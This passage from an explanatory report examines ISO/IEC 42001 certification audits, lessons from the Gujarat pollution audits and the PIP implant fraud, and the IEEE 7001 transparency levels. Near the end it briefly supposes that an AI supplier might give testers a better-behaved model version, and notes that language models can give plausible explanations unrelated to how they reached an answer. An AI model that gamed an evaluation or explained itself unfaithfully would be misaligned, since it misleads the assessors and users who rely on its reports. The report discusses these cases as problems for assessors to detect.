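People who did not take part in the audit make the final decision. The certificate gives the lender's name and location, the standard, the dates, the scope and the version of the statement of applicability. The scope might read "Development and use of credit-scoring models for personal loans, in accordance with statement of applicability version 3." The certificate must also state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. The lender can advertise its certified management system if it names the standard and the certifier, but it may not imply that the credit model is certified.

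Real certificates can also be limited to particular services. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 that its certification covered Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A customer who used a different AWS AI service could not have relied on that announcement.

The certificate lasts three years. The certifier carries out a surveillance audit at least once a year, the first within 12 months of the certification decision, and audits the whole system again in the third year. Surveillance audits can be narrower than the original audit, but they always cover complaints, internal audits, changes and earlier nonconformities. The certifier can also visit at short notice, for example to investigate a complaint. AWS's first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings.

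Between visits, the lender must tell the certifier promptly about anything that may affect its ability to meet the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include new owners, the loss of key staff and major changes to processes, but not a new version of a model. If the lender retrains its model every month, about twelve versions could go into use before the auditors return, and the auditors might look at the files for three of them.

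### What the auditors need not test

The auditors check whether the lender measured the credit model's accuracy and what it did with the results. The process does not require them to run the model or take these measurements themselves.

Annex B suggests how a lender might set a performance limit. It can pick a measure such as the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error in one number, and decide what score the model should reach. Say the lender tests its model on past loans, of which 1,000 ended in default. The model flags 1,200 borrowers as likely to default, and 660 of them did. Its precision, the share of flags that were right, is 660/1,200, or 55%. Its recall, the share of defaulters it caught, is 660/1,000, or 66%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

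F1 = 2 × (0.55 × 0.66) / (0.55 + 0.66) = 0.60

The model passes if the lender's minimum is 0.55, but the same model would fail at another lender with a minimum of 0.65, and that lender would have to respond. Both lenders can hold a certificate as long as they follow their own procedures. The score also doesn't show who the 540 wrongly flagged borrowers were. They could include a disproportionate number of young people or recent immigrants, and the auditors would probably not find out unless the lender had decided to check.

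ISO/IEC 42006 brings results into the audit to some extent, because one aim of the audit is to determine whether the client has achieved the objectives of its AI management system. If the lender promised a score of 0.65 and its records show 0.60, the auditors should notice. But the lender chooses its own objectives, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires them to be measurable only "if practicable".

Auditors consider whether the management system can keep the lender within the law, but they do not have to decide whether the lender discriminated against anyone it refused. A note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 specifies that the audit "is not a legal compliance audit". Linford & Company also tells prospective clients that certification "does not endorse any particular AI system, model, or vendor."

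### Accreditation so far

The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), in the United States, began accrediting certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 before the final AI-specific rules on their competence and audit time were published. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Schellman Becomes Certification Body for ISO AI Standard* (2024) reported ANAB's first, the compliance firm Schellman, on 2 October 2024. The rules were published nine months later as ISO/IEC 42006, which ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* now lists among its requirements. The earliest accredited certificates therefore came from firms that had not yet had to meet them.

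Canada followed in September 2025, when the Standards Council of Canada accredited MHM Advisory as its first certifier for the standard, according to *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025).

The United Kingdom began with a pilot, in which UKAS assessors watched certifiers at work in the UK, the United States, China and India. By September 2025, seven of the certifiers were close to finishing. BSI (2025) announced on 17 November that it was the first to gain UKAS accreditation, and that it was also accredited by the Dutch body, RvA. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported ISOQAR's accreditation in March 2026, and LRQA has since announced its own. The pilot is over, and UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* invites further applications.

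ANAB has accredited more certifiers, including DEKRA in November 2025 (DEKRA, 2025) and, according to BSI (2026), BSI in March 2026. BSI is the UK's member of SC 42, so it also helps write the standards it audits against.

Buyers still have to check whether each certifier is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 specifically. Linford & Company has ANAB accreditation for ISO/IEC 27001 and advertises an ISO/IEC 42001 service, but the firm states on its page that it has no accreditation for the AI standard. A customer who knew only that the firm was "ANAB-accredited" could easily miss this.

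There appears to be no reliable public count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives the totals from ISO's annual survey of certificates. It lists 16 standards, including ISO 9001 on quality (1,474,118 certificates) and ISO/IEC 27001 (96,709), but not ISO/IEC 42001. BSI, which sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits, reports from its own research that 26% of organisations are taking steps to align with the standard. This figure is weak evidence of how many hold certificates, because an organisation can take such steps without hiring an auditor.

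### The organisation sets its own limits

The main objection to ISO/IEC 42001 is that the organisation under audit chooses its own scope, risk criteria and controls. A lender, for example, could leave the chatbot it uses to chase late payers out of scope, even though the chatbot may do more harm than the credit model. It could also set risk criteria that treat a wrongly refused applicant as a minor loss of business. A careless lender with lax limits could then hold a certificate that looks the same as a careful lender's, and might even have an easier audit because it has promised less.

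The rules limit this freedom somewhat. Clause 6 requires the lender to assess consequences for individuals and society as well as its own losses. The lender must also give a reason for each control it leaves out, and the certifier must check that the scope includes the significant risks of the AI system it covers. These rules help an auditor catch gaps and contradictions in the lender's reasoning. But if the lender reasons consistently from a lax limit, ISO/IEC 42001 gives the auditor no stricter one to apply. The EU had a separate quality management standard written for the AI Act, partly because the Act deals with the risks of products rather than an organisation's own objectives.

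Still, any finer check arguably requires auditable duties first. A regulator who investigates a refused loan needs to know which version of the model scored the applicant, what data trained it and who approved its release. A lender without a management system may be unable to answer. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 also allows for finer checks, since a scheme that certifies AI products may use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid testing the same things twice.

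I think this reply is right about investigations and about checks that someone has to repeat as the model changes. It is weaker for measuring performance, because a laboratory with access to the model could run it on test applications and count the errors even if the lender had no AI policy. It also depends on someone eventually making the more detailed check, which the certificate does not require. Certification might still be worthwhile if it made lenders more careful. The evidence on that comes mostly from older schemes.

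A company that wants to buy the lender's loans can make some of these checks itself. It could ask for the statement of applicability, the risk criteria and the latest test results, and judge whether the limits are strict enough. But the lender may refuse, because ISO/IEC 42001 only requires it to make its list of controls available to interested parties "as appropriate".

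## What older certification schemes show about third-party audits

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are too new for anyone to know whether they make organisations more careful with AI. Older schemes have longer records, and many work the same way, with a company paying an outsider to check it.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays a private audit firm. The firm's auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and report to the factory and the state regulator. The written rules are strict. Audit teams need relevant degrees and must renew their certification with the regulator every two years. A firm can audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify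 auditors who file inaccurate reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with the regulator. They studied 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. A control group of 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of 233, the researchers made four changes:

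- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditors' readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

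Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also rechecked a sample of control factories. Auditors there had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limits, but the engineers found that only 56% were. The gap was even larger for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases. Auditors reported 7% of these readings as above the limit, while the engineers found 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors had made up data to show factories narrowly complying.

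Audit prices are another reason to think that many auditors did not take all the readings. Control factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a full set of measurements at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000.

Under the reform, the gap between the compliance rates reported by auditors and engineers fell from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some firms worked for both groups of factories at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new arrangement, so the change was not only due to better auditors joining.

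About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the pollution itself and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the reformed scheme. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on extremely high readings at a few control factories, and capping those readings reduces the estimated drop to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

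The reduction came mostly from water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was more than ten times over.

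The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately. They also followed the scheme for only two years, and the engineers might have begun colluding with the auditors later. Duflo and colleagues estimated the extra cost at around $1,300 per factory and, much more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300.

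### Does an ISO 14001 certificate go with less pollution?

The auditors in Gujarat had to measure something specific. ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, requires a company to have an environmental policy, objectives and procedures, but sets no limit on emissions. The company chooses and pays the certifier.

It is hard to tell whether ISO 14001 certification reduces emissions, because factories that already have low emissions may seek it to advertise the fact. Certified factories could then have lower emissions than uncertified ones even if certification had no effect.

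*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) tried to correct for this in a study of over 3,000 facilities that US law regulates as major sources of air pollution. It adjusted for each facility's past emissions and legal compliance, and for the possibility that environmental performance affects the decision to join. Certified facilities still reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. In a companion paper on nearly 3,700 facilities, Potoski and Prakash (2005) estimated that certified facilities also obeyed the law better than they would have without joining.

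This is encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001, since the "weak sword" in the title refers to weak monitoring and sanctions. But statistical adjustment is less reliable than random assignment. A new manager who cares about the environment might cut emissions and apply for a certificate in the same year, and adjusting for the factory's earlier record would not correct for this.

Other researchers are less optimistic. *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements* (2020) cites work on both sides. The findings may differ partly because some certified companies follow the standard more closely from day to day than others. A 2011 study separated ISO 14001 facilities by how well they implemented the standard and found that those that implemented it well had better environmental performance than uncertified facilities. Neither the poor implementers nor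 certified facilities as a whole differed significantly from uncertified ones.

That comparison does not fully solve the problem of better firms seeking certification. Facilities that implement a standard well may also be better run in other ways, so their results could owe little to ISO 14001. The finding is stronger evidence that an outsider can infer little from a certificate.

Researchers call the gap between an organisation's certificate and its practice "decoupling". Boiral (2007) found it in case studies of nine organisations with ISO 14001 certificates, where managers' statements about the system did not match what people did. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China chose how far to comply based on what customers wanted, whether customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected.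 A bank that buys AI software may therefore get more from a supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate if it also asks for evidence of practice, such as the release records for the last three versions.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants and sold them around the world. European law required PIP to get its quality system and the design of its implants approved by a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state designates to carry out third-party assessments. PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which approved the quality system in 1997 and renewed its approval three times. In 2004, TÜV also certified an implant design that specified silicone gel from the supplier Nusil.

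From October 2002, PIP filled many of the implants with its own unauthorised gel. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*, about 30,000 women in France and 300,000 worldwide had PIP implants, and the French authorities recorded more than 7,500 ruptures.

The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, describes what the auditors could have noticed. The auditors checked PIP's purchasing department in audits between November 2004 and February 2009. PIP deleted its purchases of unauthorised gel from the purchasing database but kept its records of Nusil gel purchases, which showed that it bought none in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 of these implants. Comparing the two figures would have shown that the implants contained something else. PIP's staff also hid the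 unauthorised gel only when they knew that auditors were coming, so an unannounced visit would probably have exposed it.

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) gives the company's side, which is that its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants, and that the criminal courts found it was a victim of the fraud. In the civil case, TÜV relied partly on ISO 17021:2006, the predecessor of ISO/IEC 17021-1. It argued that a certifier only had to carry out periodic audits and check samples unless it knew of signs that the product was defective. It also argued that comparing gel purchases with implants was complicated, because an auditor would have to pick out the Nusil orders from many others and allow for existing stocks and cancelled orders. This argument is reasonable for most years, but PIP made no Nusil purchases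 in 2004.

Courts disagreed about TÜV's liability for years. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reported that a French commercial court had found it liable in 2013, while every German court that had decided a PIP case had found it not liable. One German case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. However, if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The judgment left it to national law to decide when a notified body that failed to do so was liable to patients.

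The case then depended on what counted as evidence, and the Cour de cassation agreed with a lower court that the missing gel purchases counted. TÜV may have had no general duty to read PIP's records, but its auditors acknowledged that they had checked the purchasing accounts, and the discrepancy there justified an unannounced visit. The court upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, care and vigilance.

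The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed provisional compensation of €3,000 for each (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It rejected claims from another 6,205 women because their documents did not show that they had the model TÜV had certified. In 2023 the Cour de cassation overturned the award and sent the case to a court in Lyon, because the appeal court had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further French rulings from 2024 that the certifier could be liable for inspections it should have made.

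### What makes an audit informative

These cases suggest several conditions under which outsiders learn something from an audit that they could not have learned from the company. The table compares these conditions with the rules for ISO/IEC 42001 audits, which come from ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006.

| Condition | Evidence | Position for ISO/IEC 42001 audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The client does not choose the auditor | The same firms in Gujarat reported fewer readings as compliant at factories that had not hired them | The client chooses and can switch |
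| The client does not control the fee | A central pool paid the auditors in the Gujarat reform | The client pays, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises as a potential threat to impartiality |
| The fee covers the work | Ordinary audits in Gujarat cost less than the measurements they required | ISO/IEC 42006 governs audit time but not the price |
| Someone repeats part of the work | Engineers rechecked 20% of readings in Gujarat | Accreditation bodies assess certifiers, but neither standard requires anyone to repeat an audit |
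| The auditor can arrive unannounced | PIP hid its gel before scheduled visits | Certifiers can visit at short notice, for instance after a complaint, but need not do so routinely |
| The auditor pays for serious mistakes | French courts held TÜV responsible; auditors in Gujarat earned less for inaccuracy | Certifiers must arrange cover for their liabilities, but national law decides what they owe outsiders |
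| Someone acts on a bad result | The factories at most risk of penalties cut their pollution | Certifiers can suspend or withdraw a certificate, and any further penalty is up to customers and regulators |

The evidence is better for some conditions than for others. The Gujarat experiment supports the first four conditions together, and changing only one might achieve little. An auditor paid a higher fee who still needed the factory's business next year could simply keep the extra money. The case for unannounced visits depends more on PIP, a single and unusually deliberate fraud. The evidence on liability is weaker still, because the litigation shows that a certifier can have to pay for its mistakes but not that the prospect of a lawsuit makes certifiers more careful.

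ISO/IEC 42001 audits have a serious weakness because the organization being audited chooses and pays its certifier. The rules that bar certifiers from consulting for their clients do nothing to reduce the incentive to keep those clients. Requiring auditors to be qualified and to rotate is not enough either, since Gujarat required both of its environmental auditors and they still made up pollution readings.

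Accreditation assessors watch certifiers at work, but auditors are presumably careful when they know they are being watched. The accreditation body could come closer to the Gujarat rechecks by picking some audits at random and sending a second team afterwards. At the lender in the earlier example, where the first team read six of 24 release files, the second team could draw six of the others and see whether they had the same problems.

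Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, apply lessons from older audit systems to AI more systematically. They looked mainly at schemes in the United States, including inspections of nursing homes and safety checks on children's toys, and compared five features of their design:

- how someone chooses what to audit and sets the scope;
- how independent the auditor is;
- what access and legal protection the auditor has;
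- what professional standards apply;
- what has to happen after the audit, such as publication of the results.

Nearly all the schemes had specific rules defining an audit's scope, and all gave auditors some access to confidential information. AI audits often lack both. Raji and colleagues compare them to audits of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports, where the criteria can be so broad that approval means little. A company can also use a favourable result to distract from another problem. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a civil liberties organisation's test method while facing legal action over how it had collected people's photographs.

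They conclude that audits alone are unlikely to make the companies behind AI systems accountable, and they want a larger role for outsiders who have no contract with the company. Journalists and academics, for example, have uncovered many of the best-known cases of algorithmic bias. The company doesn't choose or pay them, but they usually have no right to see the model or its data. A certifier normally gets access through a contract, but that contract also makes the company its customer.

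### Where the analogy with AI is weak

Pollution has an agreed measure, so the engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney, repeat the test and compare the result with a legal limit of 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre. If their readings were consistently far above an auditor's, the auditor had probably been careless or dishonest. But two honest auditors could disagree about whether a lender's AI risk assessment was adequate. Paying ISO/IEC 42001 auditors for accuracy would therefore be difficult, because there is often no correct answer to compare theirs with.

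Independence also does not help if nobody has decided to measure the right thing. Raji and colleagues give the example of NIST, the US government's standards and measurement institute, which regularly tested facial recognition software. NIST did not depend on a supplier's fee in the way a private certifier does, but until 2019 it did not measure differences between demographic groups. It therefore overlooked for years that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

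The penalties differ as well. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, so the worst polluters had reason to fear an accurate report. A lender that loses its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can usually go on lending. Better audits might reveal more about how the lender manages AI without changing what it does.

In one respect, an AI system should be easier to recheck than a factory. A factory's pollution varies from day to day, so even an honest auditor's reading will differ from one taken ten days later. But a credit-scoring model should give the same scores if a second laboratory runs the same version on the same applications, and the rerun costs little. Once people agree on a measure, such as the gap in approval rates between men and women, a 20% recheck is practical.

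The laboratory would still need to know that it was testing the model customers use. PIP hid its unauthorised gel before audits, and a dishonest AI supplier could similarly send the laboratory a version that behaves better. An assessor can guard against this by opening an ordinary customer account and testing the live system without telling the supplier.

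## IEEE 7001: measuring how transparent a system is

An audit is easier to recheck when people agree on what to measure. IEEE 7001, which the UK white paper named for Layer 2, is an attempt at such a measure for transparency. It defines graded levels, each with a requirement that a system either meets or doesn't. Two assessors should therefore give the same system the same score, and a level should mean the same thing at different companies. ISO/IEC 42001 can't offer this consistency because each organisation sets its own limits.

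IEEE authorised the project in December 2016, approved the standard in December 2021 and published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). It is free to read. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the thinking behind the standard and describes the June 2020 draft. The paper is an insider's account, since Alan Winfield chaired the working group.

The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and in a form that stakeholder can understand. For example, handing over a care robot's source code would not make the robot transparent to the person it looks after.

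The word "autonomous" in the standard's title covers any system that can make decisions itself in response to data, not only robots. The published scope includes chatbots, credit scoring and medical diagnosis.

### Who needs to know what

The standard has a separate scale for each of five groups. One scale would not be enough for a care robot in an elderly person's home, for example.

- **Users** need to predict what the robot will do. The person it cares for may want to know what happens if they fall or forget their medicine.
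- **The public and bystanders** encounter systems they did not choose. A visitor should be able to tell that the robot is a machine and that it may be recording them.
- **Safety certifiers** need evidence of how the manufacturer tested the robot. At higher levels this can include source code and details of the training data.
- **Incident investigators** need a record of what the robot did before an accident, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder.
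- **Lawyers and expert witnesses** have to interpret the investigators' findings for a court or an insurer. They may also want to know how well the manufacturer manages quality and ethical risks.

It is less clear which group a rejected loan applicant belongs to. The loan officer is the user of a credit-scoring system, and the applicant is presumably a member of the public. In the draft, the scale for the public starts with the system identifying itself and continues with warnings and information about data collection. Explanations of particular decisions are on the scale for users, although the applicant probably needs them more than the loan officer does.

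### Two of the scales, level by level

Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. Winfield and colleagues give these two in a shortened form that applies only to robots:

| Level | Users | Incident investigators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
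| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation in place of a plain manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, plus high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined in the draft | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

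Suppose the care robot knocks its owner over in the kitchen. At level 1, investigators can see from a recording that the robot turned just as the owner stepped forward. At level 2, they can also check whether its sensors detected the owner and what command went to its wheels. Level 3 adds the robot's decision, such as "fetch the kettle", in a format investigators can read without the manufacturer's software. At level 4, they learn why the robot went ahead, perhaps because it classified the owner as furniture. Level 5 makes this information easier to follow.

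The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets the three below it. For users, a system can meet a higher level without meeting the lower ones, since a manufacturer can provide the simulation without the manual. An assessor therefore has to list each level a system meets for users instead of reporting only the highest.

The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed system of the time would already have or could easily add. It deliberately set many of the higher levels beyond normal practice. In 2021, answering users' "why" and "what if" questions was beyond the state of the art in robotics.

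The final standard differs from the draft in some details. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for every group, including the level 5 for users that the draft lacked. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, reviewed a later draft for the European Commission and found that it distinguished lay users, experts in the field where the system operates, and technical staff who maintain the system.

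Under the 2020 draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A robot with an adequate user manual could therefore comply even if it recorded nothing. Winfield and colleagues accept that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading and want suppliers to report the result for each group. A buyer who hears that a product "complies with IEEE 7001" should ask for all five results.

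### Setting a target and scoring against it

The standard has two procedures. A System Transparency Specification sets target levels, ideally before design begins. A System Transparency Assessment determines which levels an existing system reaches and lists the evidence.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the specification with nextVac, a fictional company that plans to make a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes. The company first visits hospitals and care homes to find out what they need, then chooses levels 1 and 2 for users and for the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers. It also explains why it did not choose higher levels. For instance, the robot has few behaviours and does not learn, so investigators would gain little from a log of its reasons. The company uses these targets to draft a product specification, which it checks for ethical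 risks and revises as necessary.

The example assessment is of RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes and an online chatbot that talks to children. An earlier study of its ethical risks found that children might come to believe the bear cares about them, that hackers might get into it, and that it kept no log for investigators. The assessment assumes that the manufacturer has since added a log.

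Winfield and colleagues give target levels only for the vacuum cleaner and achieved levels only for the bear. The achieved levels in the table below are theirs, but the required levels are invented for illustration.

| Group | Required (invented) | Achieved | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" |
| Public and bystanders | 2 | 1 | Information about what the cameras record |
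| Safety certifiers | 2 | 2 | Nothing |
| Incident investigators | 3 | 2 | A log of high-level decisions in a standard format |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 2 | Nothing |

RoboTED falls short for three groups, and the gap for bystanders is the easiest to close. The bear already announces that it is a robot when it wakes up, but a visiting child's parents also need to know what its cameras store. A notice on the box and a public web page might be enough.

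The gap for investigators is harder to close. Suppose the bear tells a child something frightening. The level 2 log should contain what the child said and what the bear replied, but not the decision behind the reply. That decision happens in the online chatbot, possibly on another company's servers, so a recorder inside the toy could not capture it. Level 3 also requires a standard log format, and Winfield and colleagues knew of none for robots in general, only for cars. A fuller log would also reduce the child's privacy, because it would hold more of their conversations.

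The manufacturer could give the bear a "why" function fairly easily now that chatbots can discuss their own replies, but the answers might be wrong or reveal something private about the child.

The assessment is only as demanding as its targets. If the manufacturer had required level 1 for bystanders and level 2 for investigators, two of the three gaps would have disappeared without any change to the bear. Winfield and colleagues recommend choosing the targets through an ethical risk assessment, but the manufacturer would normally carry that out itself. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, but it is harder to spot there because an outsider may never see a lender's internal risk criteria. Under IEEE 7001, a critic can point out that visitors learn nothing about the cameras at level 1.

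### What to disclose and how to explain

IEEE 7001 does not include guidance for designers on how to reach a level. Two newer documents from the ISO and IEC committee on AI help with parts of that task, but neither defines levels of its own.

ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), or ISO/IEC 12792, lists the kinds of information someone might disclose. It groups them under four headings:

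- **context**, such as labour practices and environmental effects;
- **the system**, including its intended purposes, the uses its supplier rules out, its limitations and how it stores logs;
- **the model**, including how the developer built it, the computing it needed and how well it works;
- **datasets**, including where the data came from, their known biases and how someone prepared them.

The taxonomy is also a European standard, and BSI's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) is the identical British edition. The lender in the earlier example could use the dataset headings as a checklist when it buys a credit model. The supplier would have to disclose those items only if the contract or the law required it.

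The other document, ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*, is a Technical Specification from September 2025 that describes methods for explaining what a model does. A March 2025 draft sorted these methods into four families. Developers can study a model's behaviour empirically, for example by removing a component and seeing what changes; apply a separate method afterwards to explain a decision; build the system from parts that people can understand; or design it to produce a rationale along with its answer. The draft also has a section on the "AI subject", the person affected by a decision, so the rejected loan applicant has a clearer place in it than in IEEE 7001.

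Soler Garrido and colleagues thought the two approaches complementary, since IEEE 7001 sets out what people should be able to learn and ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes techniques that might provide that information. But they criticised an early version of the ISO/IEC text for not comparing how mature the techniques were. Some techniques can give different explanations for the same decision when run twice, and for others it is unclear whether the explanation matches how the system reached its answer. The March 2025 draft does have an annex on concerns and limitations, which covers excessively persuasive explanations and people's tendency to read too much into explanations.

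### What an assessor can verify

At every level, an assessor checks whether the required property is demonstrably present. This works well for equipment. To check the care robot's log, an assessor can make the robot stop suddenly and then see whether the log contains the right sensor readings at the right time. A second assessor can repeat this a week later. Soler Garrido and colleagues also judged record-keeping to be the draft's strongest area. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored its coverage of requirements in the proposed EU AI Act at 0.75 for record-keeping, 0.38 for human oversight and 0.22 for information to users. The last score is surprisingly low for a transparency standard. The main reason is that the draft concentrates on explaining behaviour, while the proposed law required specific items in the instructions for use.

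Documents are harder to score consistently. Soler Garrido and colleagues found that some requirements depended on words such as "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible", which competent assessors could read differently. They also doubted that assessors would know how to test the highest levels systematically, especially those that require explanations in natural language.

Some of the evidence is about the company rather than the system. In the nextVac example, a quality management certificate is enough for level 1 on the lawyers' scale. A lawyer might reasonably want to know about the certificate, but it does not explain why a particular robot hit someone.

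The standard may also miss information that gets lost between organisations. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) sets out a different method, which starts with the questions people in each role need to answer and traces whether the information can reach them. In its case study, the organisation using a system to score candidates had not been logging informal decisions. Human staff had also scored some candidates as a fallback, and the organisation did not know which ones. The organisation then began logging the decisions, and the supplier had to disclose which candidates people had scored. An assessor who only checked the software's features could easily have overlooked both problems. But like IEEE 7001, this method depends on someone first deciding who needs to know what.

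A high score is evidence that people can find out how a system behaves, but the behaviour may still be bad. A credit model could log every decision and still discriminate against some applicants. More explanation can also make people trust a system too much. Winfield and colleagues cite 2020 work by Kaur and colleagues, which found that explanation tools made people overconfident in a model.

### Robots and language models

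Parts of the standard suit language models well. The lowest level for the public requires a system to identify itself as a machine, which matters more for a chatbot, which people could mistake for a person, than for a vacuum cleaner. Logging also carries over to chatbots, whose logs could hold the user's message, any retrieved documents, the reply and the model version instead of sensor readings and wheel commands.

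User manuals work less well for general chatbots. A hospital vacuum cleaner's manual can describe nearly all of its limited behaviours, but people can ask a chatbot almost anything, and its supplier can't list in advance how it will respond. The supplier may also replace the model every few months, and an assessor would then need to check again which levels the chatbot meets.

Rule-based robots and neural networks differ most in how their actions can be explained. A robot that chooses actions by explicit rules can log the rule it followed, which is the actual reason for the action, but a neural network has no such rules to log. Winfield and colleagues raised this problem when they asked whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but can't understand the resulting behaviour.

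In 2021 it was hard to build a robot that could answer "why did you just do that?" A chatbot now readily answers both that question and "what would you do if …?", so it would reach levels 3 and 4 if an assessor checked only that the function exists. The standard's definition of transparency also requires the answers to be honest, which is difficult to establish because a language model can give plausible reasons that have little to do with how it reached its answer.

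An assessor can test this to some extent. Suppose a CV-ranking tool built on a language model gives lack of management experience as its reason for ranking a candidate low. The assessor could add management experience to the CV, change nothing else and rerun the tool. If the ranking hardly changes, and the same happens with many other CVs, the tool's explanations are unreliable. If the ranking improves, the explanation is probably at least partly right, but the tool may also have marked the candidate down for their age, which the assessor would have to test separately.

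### Evidence of use, and an error in the UK roadmap

Winfield and colleagues suggested judging the standard's success by whether people apply it to real systems and whether committees write versions for particular fields, such as healthcare or autonomous vehicles. There is little public evidence of either. RoboTED and nextVac are both fictional, and IEEE listed no active projects for the working group in December 2025. Researchers do know the standard, and *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes both of its procedures. Companies may be using the standard internally without publishing their scores.

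IEEE also runs CertifAIEd, a programme that certifies AI systems and covers transparency among other subjects. The IEEE Standards Association describes IEEE 7001 as complementing the wider ethics certification programme behind CertifAIEd, so a CertifAIEd mark does not necessarily show a system's levels under IEEE 7001.

DSIT's 2025 roadmap incorrectly stated that IEEE 7001 "requires that all government-funded AI systems adhere to appropriate transparency standards". IEEE's published scope covers autonomous systems in general, with particular attention to those that could cause harm, and does not mention government funding. Like other technical standards, IEEE 7001 is also voluntary, and IEEE cannot impose it on anyone.

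*Standards, frameworks, and legislation for artificial intelligence (AI) transparency* (Lund, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar mistake by describing the higher levels as mandatory for critical systems such as autonomous vehicles. Winfield and colleagues only expected that safety-critical systems would generally need higher levels.

DSIT gave no source for its statement, but governments could make something like it true. In a letter to the US Agency for International Development, IEEE (2024) suggested that the standard could guide decisions about where to consider transparency levels and "potentially" mandate them, and that a buyer could write a specification before procurement. For example, a UK department that wanted a chatbot for benefit claimants could set target levels for all five groups in the tender and make payment depend on an independent assessment. The contract would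 then require the supplier to meet those levels.

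## Bias standards and New York City's audits of hiring tools

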